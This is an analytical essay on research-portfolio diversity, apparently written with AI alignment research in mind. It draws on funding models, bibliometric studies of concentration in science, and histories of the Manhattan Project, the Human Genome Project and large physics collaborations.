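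Central allocation can keep research varied only if the funder knows about all the work in the field and can influence a large part of it. Public funders seldom have that much influence where companies pay for most of the research, as they do in the United States. Separate funders could also keep research varied by coordinating, so that one branches out when another puts all its money into a single topic.

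The case for supporting weaker approaches is stronger on rugged landscapes, because an approach may deserve money even when everyone correctly judges it to be worse.

### Six approaches or two

Whether a planner should fund many approaches or a few depends on how much extra resources raise an approach's chance of working. Suppose six independent approaches each have a 10 percent chance of working. The chance that all six fail is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 47 percent.

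Now suppose the planner puts everything into two of the approaches. To reach the same 47 percent, each must have a chance of about 27 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.27)² ≈ 0.47

Each of the two approaches gets three times the resources, but unless its chance of success also nearly triples, the concentrated programme is less likely than a broader one to find an approach that works.

Kitcher's two formulas lead to opposite conclusions about whether this is likely. Suppose there are 60 researchers, and each approach has at most a 30 percent chance of working, however many people join it. Under diminishing returns, the first ten people give an approach a third of that maximum chance, and each further ten add a third of whatever remains. With a minimum useful scale, an approach needs all 60 people to reach the maximum. Thirty people get it halfway there, and ten get it only 7 percent of the way.

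| How the 60 researchers are divided | Chance that at least one approach works, with diminishing returns | Chance with a minimum useful scale |
|---|---|---|
| Six approaches, ten people each | 47 percent | 13 percent |
| Two approaches, 30 people each | 38 percent | 28 percent |
| One approach, 60 people | 27 percent | 30 percent |

Merging six small groups into one large one cuts the chance of success by almost half if returns diminish as a group grows, but more than doubles it if a group needs a minimum size to be useful. A planner with more people can often avoid this dilemma. With 360 researchers, all six approaches could reach their full potential even if each needed a minimum group size, and the chance that at least one worked would be 88 percent.

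Some kinds of alignment research may gain more from pooled resources than others. A theoretical idea may need only a few people and benefit little from dozens more, while a method that has to be tested on very large models may achieve nothing below a certain amount of computing power. A planner who concentrated resources in the same way for both would reduce the variety of theoretical work without gaining much in return.

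A planner who noticed that two of the six approaches depend on the same doubtful assumption could merge them and lose little, but one who missed this might cut the only approach that avoids the assumption.

### One refusal or several chances

The planner's calculations assume that it already knows about the approaches and has judged them fairly. But someone with an unusual idea first has to persuade a funder to pay for it. If each funder independently has a 20 percent chance of accepting the idea, its chance of being funded is 20 percent with one funder and about 67 percent with five (1 − 0.8⁵).

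The advantage shrinks if the funders think alike. Suppose that all five make the same decision half the time and decide independently the rest of the time. The chance that at least one accepts then falls to 44 percent. If they always agree, five funders are no better than one. The number of organisations in a field is therefore a poor guide to how many independent chances an unusual idea has.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares centralised and decentralised organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives the formulas for two decision-makers who each accept a project with probability p. If either can approve it alone, its chance of approval is p(2 − p). In a hierarchy, both must approve it, and the chance is p². An idea that each would accept 20 percent of the time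 has a 36 percent chance of approval if either can approve it and a 4 percent chance if both must.

Independent decision-makers accept more bad projects than hierarchies do, but hierarchies reject more good ones. The same reasoning applies to larger groups. In the table, each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of accepting an unusual but good proposal and a 10 percent chance of accepting a worthless one.

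| Rule | Good but unusual proposal | Worthless proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20 percent | 10 percent |
| Any one of five can approve | 67 percent | 41 percent |
| Three of five must approve | 6 percent | 1 percent |
| Two levels must both approve | 4 percent | 1 percent |

Letting anyone approve a project is expensive when good ideas are rare. If only five proposals in a hundred are good, the "any one of five" rule would fund about three of them, along with 39 worthless ones. The two-level hierarchy would fund about one worthless proposal and probably none of the good ones. Whether the first result is better depends on how much a success is worth and how cheaply funders can detect a failing project. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also accounts for the cost of evaluating projects, and calculates how large a committee should be and how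 many members should have to agree.

The rule for approving funding matters more than the number of organisations. The same five reviewers give an unusual idea a 67 percent chance of funding if it needs one supporter, but a 6 percent chance if it needs three. A consolidated project could therefore keep much of the advantage of separate funders by letting each of several senior researchers fund work without the others' consent. But large public organisations usually have more than one level of approval, and a project handling dangerous or secret work would have particular reasons to add levels.

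The formulas don't account for approaches that need a large minimum budget. Five funders with a fifth of the money each can give an idea more chances of acceptance, but they may each have too little to fund such an approach. A single funder with all the money can fund it if persuaded.

### A funder that recognises only familiar ideas

Critics often accuse research funders, including the main American science agencies and many of their counterparts abroad, of preferring small, safe advances (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, *Choose Your Moments*, 2023). Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* simulates how such a preference could affect a field with one central funder.

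The simulation uses a landscape of possible projects, where height represents the value of a project's result. The largest landscapes represent a broad topic, with 10,000 or more possible projects and one researcher for every 200 projects. Grants last two to seven years. Researchers whose grants have ended compete with newcomers for new grants, and about one candidate in five succeeds. Each run covers 50 years.

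Avin compared several ways of choosing which proposals to fund. An all-knowing funder, included as an ideal for comparison, always picked the most valuable proposals. A second funder, representing peer review, picked the most valuable proposals only from those similar to present or past projects. A third renewed the original researchers' grants, and a fourth drew lots. Avin later added a mixed system he called triage, which awarded half the grants by peer review and the other half by lottery among the unfamiliar proposals that peer review would have ignored.

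On large landscapes, the lottery and the mixed system produced much more valuable research in total than peer review. Peer reviewers kept funding work close to what the field had already done, which left most of the landscape unexplored. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, an earlier draft, reports that on small landscapes choosing by past success did slightly better than choosing at random, because there was less unfamiliar territory to miss.

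Part of the difference came from how the value of projects changed over time. Repeating a finished project was worth nothing. In some runs, a major discovery also reduced the value of similar projects and created new opportunities at random elsewhere. On large landscapes with all these changes, the lottery did about as well as the all-knowing funder, which always took the best project available at the time. The assumption that new opportunities appear far from old discoveries favours exploration, and Avin says more research is needed on how often this happens.

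The result also depends on how far beyond familiar projects the reviewers can judge. Avin set this limit at two steps, based on an earlier experiment in which reviewers gave their highest scores to proposals that were about half new, and much lower scores to proposals that were more than 70 percent new. The lottery still beat peer review when the limit was three steps, but its advantage disappeared as the limit rose further. The mixed system stayed ahead even at four or five steps.

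Avin's model has only one funder, so it can't show whether several would do better. Its researchers are equally able and share nothing until their grants end. Both assumptions favour a lottery, because real reviewers can also judge whether applicants are competent, and real researchers can persuade reviewers that an unfamiliar idea makes sense. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single simplified model. But the simulation shows that one funder can explore a field well or badly with the same budget, depending on how it chooses what to fund.

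### Ways to protect unpopular work

The simplest safeguard is to reserve part of the budget for approaches that would otherwise go unfunded. Its value depends on who awards the money. Avin notes that some funders set money aside for risky research but often award it through peer review, giving reviewers different instructions. If the same reviewers choose, they may pick the risky proposals that look most familiar. The reserved share also has to be large enough to be useful. With a minimum useful scale of 60 people, a reserved group of six would achieve only about 3 percent of an approach's potential.

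Long grants protect researchers from having to show early success, and are most useful where switching methods is slow. A laboratory that has spent years building equipment and training staff for one method can't easily take up another, or return to the first after losing its funding. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* notes that moving scientists between methods is difficult in practice, and emphasises planned training and recruitment instead. A project that wanted experts on an unpopular approach in five years might have to start hiring them now.

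Protected researchers also take a personal risk, because people who work on less promising ideas are less likely to make discoveries and get credit for them. A fair system would compensate them, perhaps with secure jobs. But a long grant can sustain a bad approach, and if the funder never stops supporting it, the field stays permanently divided instead of having transient diversity.

Lotteries deal with a different problem. Reviewers may disagree about which approaches are promising, or they may all favour familiar ones. In a common design, reviewers reject clearly poor proposals, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots for the rest. A weighted lottery gives better-rated proposals a higher chance but still leaves the others some chance. When Avin wrote, New Zealand's Health Research Council was trying out such a lottery, while funders in Australia actively opposed the idea.

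A lottery can't fund a wider range of approaches than applicants propose. If nine out of ten applicants follow the most popular approach, there is a 35 percent chance that a draw for ten grants will fund only that approach. The funder could avoid this by drawing separately for each approach, but it would then have to decide what counts as a separate approach. A lottery is also a poor way to allocate something that can't be divided, such as a single training run that would use most of a project's computing power for months.

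All these safeguards depend on a decision-maker who could later remove them. When several organisations fund a field, cutting off an approach entirely takes several decisions. In a consolidated project, one new director or a smaller budget could end it, and unpopular work is an obvious target for cuts.

### Paying for several approaches early and choosing later

A planner can fund several approaches early in a project and choose between them later, once research has reduced the uncertainty. The economist Richard Nelson argued for doing this in 1961, and some large state projects have worked this way.

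Suppose that three approaches each have a 40 percent chance of working and would each cost $100 million to develop fully. The first $5 million of that pays for a stage that shows whether the approach will work. A planner that commits to one approach at the start spends up to $100 million for a 40 percent chance of success. If it instead pays for the first stage of all three, it spends $15 million, and then at most another $95 million to finish one that works. This raises the chance of success to 78 percent for at most $110 million. Developing all three fully would give the same chance for $300 million.

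The savings depend on a cheap first stage that gives reliable information. If the first stage cost $80 million, the planner would have to spend $240 million before choosing. If its results were no better than a guess, the extra approaches would add almost nothing, because the planner would still be picking one to develop at random.

Alignment research may often fail the second condition. A method can work well on today's models and fail on more capable ones, so an early comparison may favour whichever approach gives quick results. Brackbill and Centola's fully connected groups made this mistake when they copied the best model after one round. A planner can reduce the risk by setting the date of the comparison in advance and keeping a small group on each rejected approach, so someone can resume the work if the chosen approach fails.

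## What publication records show about concentration in science

Scientists leave detailed records of who worked together, who paid for the work, what came of it and who cited it. Several groups of researchers have searched these records for signs that concentration harms science. The planner in a model knows how many approaches exist and what chance each has of working, and an experimenter knows the best answer to the puzzle, but nobody knows these things about real research.

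Publication records cover decades of work by people whose careers depended on the results, so they are more realistic than a two-week contest. But they contain only what people tried and published. They can show whether a result held up, whether a field's topics narrowed, or which papers attracted attention, but not directly whether the field missed a better approach.

The studies also measure different kinds of concentration. A field can have large teams, a dominant scientist or a huge number of papers without a central funder, and a central funder can support many small, largely independent teams.

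### Claims that overlapping teams support

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, examined 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene. They compared the claims with the results of robotic tests of thousands of compounds on cells. A claim counted as replicated if the tests showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

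About 60 percent of the claims replicated where the robots' results were consistent across different cells and doses. Claims from a single paper replicated 19 percent more often than expected by chance, and the claims with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5 percent more often than expected by chance.

Danchev and colleagues then looked at 2,493 claims supported by more than one paper. They called a claim's research community centralised if a few scientists had written many of the papers about it and most of the others had written only one. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds in the least centralised. For example, a claim with an 80 percent chance of replicating in the least centralised community would have about a 59 percent chance in the most centralised. Claims studied only by a centralised community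 were about as likely to replicate as claims from a single paper, even when many papers supported them.

One likely reason is that overlapping teams tend to use the same methods and rely on the same earlier research, so they repeat each other's mistakes. Pairs of papers that shared an author agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for pairs that did not.

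These are associations, and causation could also run the other way, with a false claim making the community that studies it look centralised. Many separate teams can find a real effect and publish it, but most teams that look for an effect that isn't real will fail and may never publish, leaving only papers by the group that first reported it.

Danchev and colleagues connect their findings to simulations like Zollman's, but they did not measure how widely scientists shared results. All the claims they studied were in published papers that anyone in the field could read. The papers differed in how much their authors, methods and sources overlapped. In a consolidated project, that overlap would depend more on pooled staff and equipment than on shared information. A project could reduce the risk from overlap by having separate people check important results with different methods. It would lose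 some efficiency, since Danchev and colleagues note that people who have worked together before are more productive and more likely to finish their projects.

The study also measured whether claims were right, and a field can publish reliable results about an inferior approach. But replication still matters to the search for good approaches, because an unreliable result can lead researchers to drop a good one or keep a bad one.

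### Fields that lose a leading scientist

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened to research topics after a dominant scientist died. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Using a program that groups papers by subject, they found the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently worked and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

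This study comes closer to an experiment than the other studies of publication records, because the timing of a death usually has little to do with the state of the subfield. The two sets of subfields had developed similarly before the deaths, and the main results were similar for sudden and expected deaths.

After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield than they would otherwise have done. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 percent more, and within five years their extra papers made up for the collaborators' missing ones. The increase was greatest among papers that later became highly cited:

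| Where the paper ranked by later citations | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the scientist |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3 percent |
| Second quarter | +1 percent |
| Third quarter | +3 percent |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13 percent |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26 percent |
| Top 1 percent | +38 percent |

(The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero.)

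Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its main questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere, and almost all of the growth came from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield. This is some of the best evidence that a field can neglect useful ideas while a dominant figure is active, but it doesn't show that the new ideas were better than the old ones. Citations show that other scientists used the newcomers' papers, but Azoulay and colleagues found that these papers did not usually displace earlier work.

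Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists. Outsiders' papers increased by about 13 percent after the death of a scientist with an above-average citation record, but by only about 4 percent after the death of one with a weaker record. The eminent scientists had not kept outsiders out by controlling grant funding. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals.

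Former collaborators may also have discouraged newcomers. In the subfields of the most cited scientists, outsiders' papers increased by about 14 percent where few or no collaborators had served on grant panels, but did not clearly increase where more collaborators had. The increase seemed smaller in subfields where people mostly worked with each other or agreed closely on questions and methods, though that difference could be due to chance. These comparisons between subfields show only correlations.

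The study is therefore mainly about prestige, which is not one of the three things that consolidation merges. Central allocation could add to the effect of prestige, because the head of a national project might have both an eminent scientist's reputation and control of the budget.

The newcomers did not publish more papers overall. They moved into the subfield from other work, so the variety they added there may have reduced variety elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that a dominant scientist can help a young field by giving it shared assumptions and methods to build on. They warn that the pattern may differ in other fields, especially those that need expensive, specialised equipment, where insiders would be more likely to take over.

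### Small teams and large teams

The best-known evidence against large-scale science concerns the number of authors on a paper. Lingfei Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. The 2019 *Nature* version covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

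They used a disruption index, which depends on whether later papers cite a paper alone or together with the work it built on. After the light bulb replaced the candle, people writing about lighting had less reason to mention candles. In the same way, a disruptive paper replaces its sources, while a developmental paper leads people to cite both:

disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A paper's disruption score is (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C), where A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its sources, and C is the number that cite at least one of its sources but not the paper. If A is 60, B is 20 and C is 120, the score is 40 ÷ 200, or 0.2. Scores range from −1 (completely developmental) to 1 (completely disruptive).

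Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. A scientist working alone was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the most cited 5 percent, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5 percent. Small teams drew more on old and unpopular ideas, while large teams built on recent successes. Some of the difference in disruption arose because large and small teams have different members and study different subjects, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and accounted for their content.

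The pattern held in about 90 percent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions included engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals. For both reasons, the result is weaker evidence about AI research than the size of the dataset suggests.

### The dispute over the disruption index

Critics argue that large teams score low on the index because they cite more sources. If a paper has 60 sources instead of six, a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of them. This moves some later papers from A to B and adds others to C, and both changes tend to lower a positive score.

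*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adjusted for changes in citation habits and found that disruption rose with team size, but only by 0.09 standard deviations between teams of two and teams of 25. Most papers score very close to zero, so ranking them, as Wu and colleagues did, can make tiny differences look large.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to find out why the studies disagreed. They ran 320 versions of the analysis on the same set of papers from 2000 to 2005, varying the definition of disruption, the years of citations they counted and the factors they adjusted for. Larger teams had clearly lower disruption scores in 222 versions and clearly higher ones in 38.

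Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 versions of the analysis they considered most defensible. These compared the same authors in teams of different sizes, adjusted for the number of citations, and allowed at least ten years for citations to build up. Larger teams had clearly lower disruption scores in 58 of the 60, but the effect was very small: on average, a team of seven scored about 0.05 standard deviations lower than a team of two. The difference between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was six times as large. They concluded that, for practical purposes, small and large teams contribute about equally to both kinds of research.

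Two papers from October 2026 reopened the argument. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) analysed 47 million publications. They randomly deleted cited sources from larger teams' papers until those papers had as many as single authors' papers, and found that larger teams then had higher disruption scores than smaller ones. They then proposed an index that averages a separate score for each source. On this index, the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

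The test of the new index used six collections of papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize-winning work. A randomly chosen breakthrough scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 26 to 79 percent for the original index.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that an important paper need not be disruptive. One of their examples is a Nobel Prize-winning 1995 paper on making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that forms at extremely low temperatures, from sodium atoms. Another group had just made one from rubidium, and the sodium paper confirmed and extended that discovery. It scored −0.55 on the original index but +0.61 on the new one.

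The new index gives equal weight to every source, including rarely cited ones that can barely lower the score. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its sources has 100. Even if every paper that cites the source also cites the newer paper, the score for that source is (900 − 100) ÷ 1,000, or 0.8. A long list of rarely cited sources can therefore outweigh the one famous discovery that a paper extends. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, the original index classed 107 as developmental, and the new one classed 106 of those as disruptive.

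Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of sources and found that teams were more likely than single authors to write very developmental ones. This supports half of the original claim, but it doesn't show that small teams are more likely to write very disruptive papers, which matters more for exploring new approaches. The two groups disagree about whether scores on the original index fall when papers cite more sources.

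Current evidence suggests that any link between team size and disruption is weak, and that its direction depends on the measure. Even a strong link would be weak evidence about the effects of consolidation, because team size doesn't show whether research is consolidated. A single national project could consist of fifty teams of three, and ten independent laboratories could write one paper with a hundred authors.

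Another finding by Wu and colleagues is more relevant to central allocation, although it relies on the same disputed index. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, small teams' papers developed existing ideas as much as large teams' papers did. Reviewers may have preferred safe proposals, or applicants may have written what they thought reviewers wanted. Small teams may also have felt bound to the plan they had proposed, even if they had a better idea along the way. Funding many small teams may therefore do little for variety if they all have to satisfy the same kind of reviewer.

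### What citations leave out

Every version of the index assumes that authors cite a paper because they learned from it. Leibel and Bornmann point out that authors also cite papers to criticise them, to support an argument or out of habit. These reasons are hard to distinguish in a citation database.

A more serious problem for this subject is that the studies mostly leave out ideas that nobody took up. Huang and Xie excluded papers with no citations, and Wu and colleagues' main results cover only work cited at least once. A good approach that a community dropped before anyone cited it would not appear in the results. Tests against prizes have the same limitation, because committees can only reward discoveries that scientists eventually recognised.

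Low disruption scores could come from a field that settled on an approach too early, or from one that chose well and is now making steady progress. Once a community has found the best approach, most of its papers should be developmental, so a low score is not a sign of premature convergence.

### Fields with too many papers to follow

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Chu and Evans examined 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations between them. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous, and the list of most cited papers changed less. New papers were less likely to disrupt earlier work or to become highly cited. The few that did become highly cited did not gain attention gradually.

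One possible reason is that researchers who can't keep up with everything rely on well-known papers. If so, sharing more results would not necessarily expose people to more ideas. But Chu and Evans measured the number of papers in a field, not how freely scientists shared them or who controlled the money. Merging ten laboratories would not by itself change how many papers they wrote, and a project that combined small results into fewer, fuller reports might make the field easier to follow.

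Chu and Evans also say they cannot rule out the effect of time. A young field may try many ideas, find a productive one and then grow because of it. In that case the famous papers would have caused the growth, and the concentration of citations would be the convergence that is supposed to follow transient diversity. In an editorial, the American Institute of Physics asked whether averaging over a category as broad as applied physics, which combines subjects of very different ages, could create misleading correlations.

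### Where the money goes

Studies of funding, which seem closest to the question of central allocation, usually measure how unevenly money is divided among researchers, not how many bodies award it. That unevenness doesn't reveal the number of funders, since a single funder can spread its money widely and twenty can all choose the same few people.

In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020), Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen reviewed research on whether funders get more for their money by giving large amounts to a few elite scientists or smaller amounts to many. They screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. They wrote in Research Professional News that the results were not clear-cut and that many of the studies had conceptual weaknesses.

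Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* that extra funding achieves less when it goes to researchers who already have a lot. This fits Kitcher's formula for diminishing returns. But studies of typical grants would not reveal that an approach only becomes useful at a certain scale if nobody had funded it at that scale.

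Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that a small elite of researchers and a very select group of topics received much of the money. Denmark has several public and private funders, so having more than one did not prevent this concentration. They suggest that the funders had overlapping priorities, relied heavily on judgements of excellence, and did not coordinate. Their explanation supports the case for a central body that keeps track of the whole field. But the records don't show whether the neglected topics deserved more money, or whether a central body would have given it to them.

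Concentrated funding can also last because of how funders measure success. Katz and Matter (2017) found that funding for biomedical research in the United States became more unequal between 1985 and 2015, and that researchers who started among the best funded tended to stay there. Researchers' funding also strongly predicted their scores on the usual measures of scientific performance. A funder that uses those measures to choose between approaches may therefore favour those that have already received funding.

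## How large state projects handled rival approaches

Histories of large state projects often show which approaches were rejected, because someone had to decide what to fund. Publication records rarely show this. Central control did not always limit a project to one approach. The Manhattan Project built plants for several rival methods at once, while the American fusion programme narrowed to one main design as its budget shrank.

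### Several routes to a bomb

An atomic bomb needed either plutonium, which only nuclear reactors could produce in quantity, or uranium-235, which makes up 0.72 percent of natural uranium. Scientists had identified seven methods of separating uranium-235 by 1941, according to Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011). The Department of Energy reports that a review in May 1942 found none of the leading routes clearly ahead and recommended pursuing all of them. James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, warned that spring that discarding some methods early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

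Committees made the main choices. According to an official Department of Energy history (2010), the Military Policy Committee cancelled work on centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it, on 12 November 1942. Conant and General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's director, had recommended this. Parts of the test centrifuge kept failing because of vibration (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). However, in the original minutes, held by the National Security Archive (1942), the committee ruled out a centrifuge plant only "at this time".

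The committee moved three other methods to full-scale construction without building pilot plants first. Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium gas through fine barriers, which the lighter atoms cross slightly faster. The electromagnetic method uses magnets to separate atoms by weight. The third method made plutonium in reactors.

A review group led by the engineer Warren Lewis disagreed with this plan. It doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium, and wanted only a small plant. Conant objected that it was the one method that might supply enough for a bomb in 1944, because gaseous diffusion would yield nothing until its whole plant was running. The two sides compromised, and President Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December. He authorised $500 million at first, but the project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

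The leaders had also set aside thermal diffusion, which separates uranium using differences in temperature, because it looked less promising. But the physicist Philip Abelson kept developing it for the Navy. The other uranium plants were in trouble by June 1944, when Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using Abelson's method to enrich uranium slightly before it entered those plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant. By the following April, uranium was passing through the thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants in turn.

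Lenfle thinks combining the methods very probably saved the uranium route. The case supports both separate funders and central management. The Navy kept an approach going after the main project had passed it over, and the project's leaders could see where it would fit and fund it immediately. Lenfle argues that managing parallel approaches requires someone with authority over the whole project. The methods were unusually easy to combine because each one turned uranium into slightly richer uranium. Approaches that rest on conflicting assumptions may not have a common product that lets them be combined.

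A rejected method proved useful in plutonium chemistry too. The chemist Glenn Seaborg and engineers from DuPont worked on four ways to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. DuPont chose one based on bismuth phosphate in 1943, although even Seaborg saw little difference between it and the original favourite, lanthanum fluoride. A pilot plant then showed that bismuth phosphate did not work for one of the later steps but lanthanum fluoride did, so the full-scale plant used both.

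Centrifuges became the standard way to enrich uranium after engineers in the Soviet Union and elsewhere solved the mechanical problems. Dropping them in 1942 was probably still right for a project trying to build a bomb by 1945, so whether a project drops an approach too early depends partly on its deadline.

### The backup that became essential

Los Alamos worked on two main bomb designs. In the gun design, ordinary explosives fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In the implosion design, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The gun design seemed much more reliable, and the laboratory expected it to work with both materials.

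The physicist Seth Neddermeyer proposed exploring implosion, and Oppenheimer agreed to a small programme, according to Sciencemadness' *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'*. Oppenheimer and Groves had decided from the outset not to rely on one design. Implosion gained support in late 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann's calculations suggested that it would need less material and that the plutonium could be less pure. Oppenheimer then assigned the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky to perfect it, according to the Department of Energy.

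In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples made by a different process. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, the chain reaction would start before the pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July, further tests had convinced Groves and Oppenheimer that a plutonium gun would never work. That left them without a design for a plutonium bomb, and they did not yet have enough uranium for a gun-type bomb.

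Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. He also kept the staff and equipment needed to resume work on the plutonium gun within a month, in case the scientists had misread the new results. The scientists settled the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July. The United States dropped a bomb of this kind on Nagasaki on 9 August.

| Approach | Status in early 1943 | What happened to it |
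|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Cancelled | The project never built a plant |
| Gaseous diffusion | Full-scale plant approved | Became the second stage of enrichment |
| Electromagnetic separation | Full-scale plant approved | Became the last stage of enrichment |
| Thermal diffusion | Left to the Navy | Added in 1944 as the first stage |
| Uranium gun | Expected to follow from the plutonium gun | Used at Hiroshima |
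| Plutonium gun | First priority | Abandoned in July 1944 |
| Implosion | Small backup | Used at Nagasaki |

The small implosion group could not have finished the bomb alone, but it was valuable because it had already worked on the problem for over a year when the whole laboratory needed implosion. Reserving some resources for unpopular approaches can therefore be useful even if they are too few to complete any of the approaches, as long as the project can expand one quickly.

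The project could afford this much duplication because it had almost unlimited money and the help of much of American industry. Groves's rule was to build both methods if one was good and the other promising, because time mattered more than money. He funded several approaches at once because there was no time to try them one after another, whereas in Kitcher's example of two rival theories, urgency could count against dividing a fixed number of researchers. Lenfle thinks that with more time, the leaders would probably have done more basic research before building anything.

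### Secrecy between sites, discussion within one

Groves divided knowledge of the Manhattan Project into compartments. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed for their jobs, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. Los Alamos was an exception, because Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists had to talk freely to solve difficult problems.

Los Alamos held a weekly colloquium on its technical work. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves complained that the scientists were discussing too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from the Chicago and Oak Ridge sites, although the laboratory needed this information.

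The result was a well-connected group with few links to the other sites, somewhat like the partly separate teams in Fang and colleagues' simulations. But Groves restricted communication to protect secrets, not to preserve a variety of ideas, and there is little evidence that the restrictions preserved one. Both bomb designs survived inside the most open part of the project. Scientists working on the gun could hear about implosion's problems every week, but Oppenheimer decided whether work on implosion continued, and he kept people on it. This is an example of a director supporting an approach that looked weaker while researchers shared their results.

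Secrecy gave the project's leaders unusual freedom to spend. As long as the White House backed Groves, he could build expensive plants based on unproven methods without the usual political scrutiny. Despite the secrecy, two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately passed information about the bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

### A rival outside the Human Genome Project

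The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded international effort, begun in 1990, to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Machines could read only a few hundred letters at a time, so scientists had to break DNA into fragments and use the overlaps to order them. The public project first divided the genome into pieces of roughly 150,000 letters and worked out where each one belonged. It then broke up, read and reassembled each piece separately.

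In 1997 James Weber and Eugene Myers proposed a quicker method, breaking up the whole genome at once and having computers reassemble it. The public project kept its own method. Critics of the proposal feared that a computer would join fragments from the wrong places, because much of human DNA consists of repeated sequences.

The next year Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, that planned to use the rejected method and finish in three years. Celera and publicly funded scientists showed that the method could work on the much smaller genome of the fruit fly. The public project brought forward its plans for a rough draft and concentrated most of its work in a few large centres. Competition thus made the project more centralised, although it also led to a trial of another method. The two sides announced their drafts of the human genome together in June 2000.

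The public project released its data every day and Celera combined them with its own, so Celera's result was not a clean test of the two methods. Leaders of the public project later argued that the result therefore did not show that Celera's method could work alone on the human genome. Celera's scientists disputed this. But the public researchers who sequenced the mouse genome soon adopted a version of Celera's method, combining it with mapping.

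A single project could have paid a small team to test the idea, as Oppenheimer did with implosion. Here, testing it took a rival with its own money. Because the rivalry was partly a race to finish the same task, much of its effect was on speed. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral prefers the Human Genome Project to nuclear weapons as a model for AI. But as a precedent for consolidation, it includes a competitor that the public project did not control.

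### Separate teams with shared equipment

At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, two large collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, study proton collisions with detectors of different designs. Each has its own staff and analyses its own data. In July 2012 both announced that they had found a new particle of about the same mass, later confirmed as the Higgs boson. A fault in one detector or one team's analysis could not easily have produced both results.

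Two teams can still find the same false signal by chance. In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, both reported a few more pairs of photons than expected at about the same energy. Physicists wrote hundreds of papers on possible causes, but the excess disappeared when the teams collected more data in 2016.

The Event Horizon Telescope links observatories around the world to photograph black holes. Its data are sparse, so researchers have to make assumptions to turn them into a picture, and they might produce the bright ring they expect to see. To guard against this, Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration*, the collaboration kept four imaging groups apart so that one group's results could not influence the others' expectations, and it varied the methods and assumptions. A ring appeared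 consistently, and the picture the collaboration released in 2019 was an average of several images.

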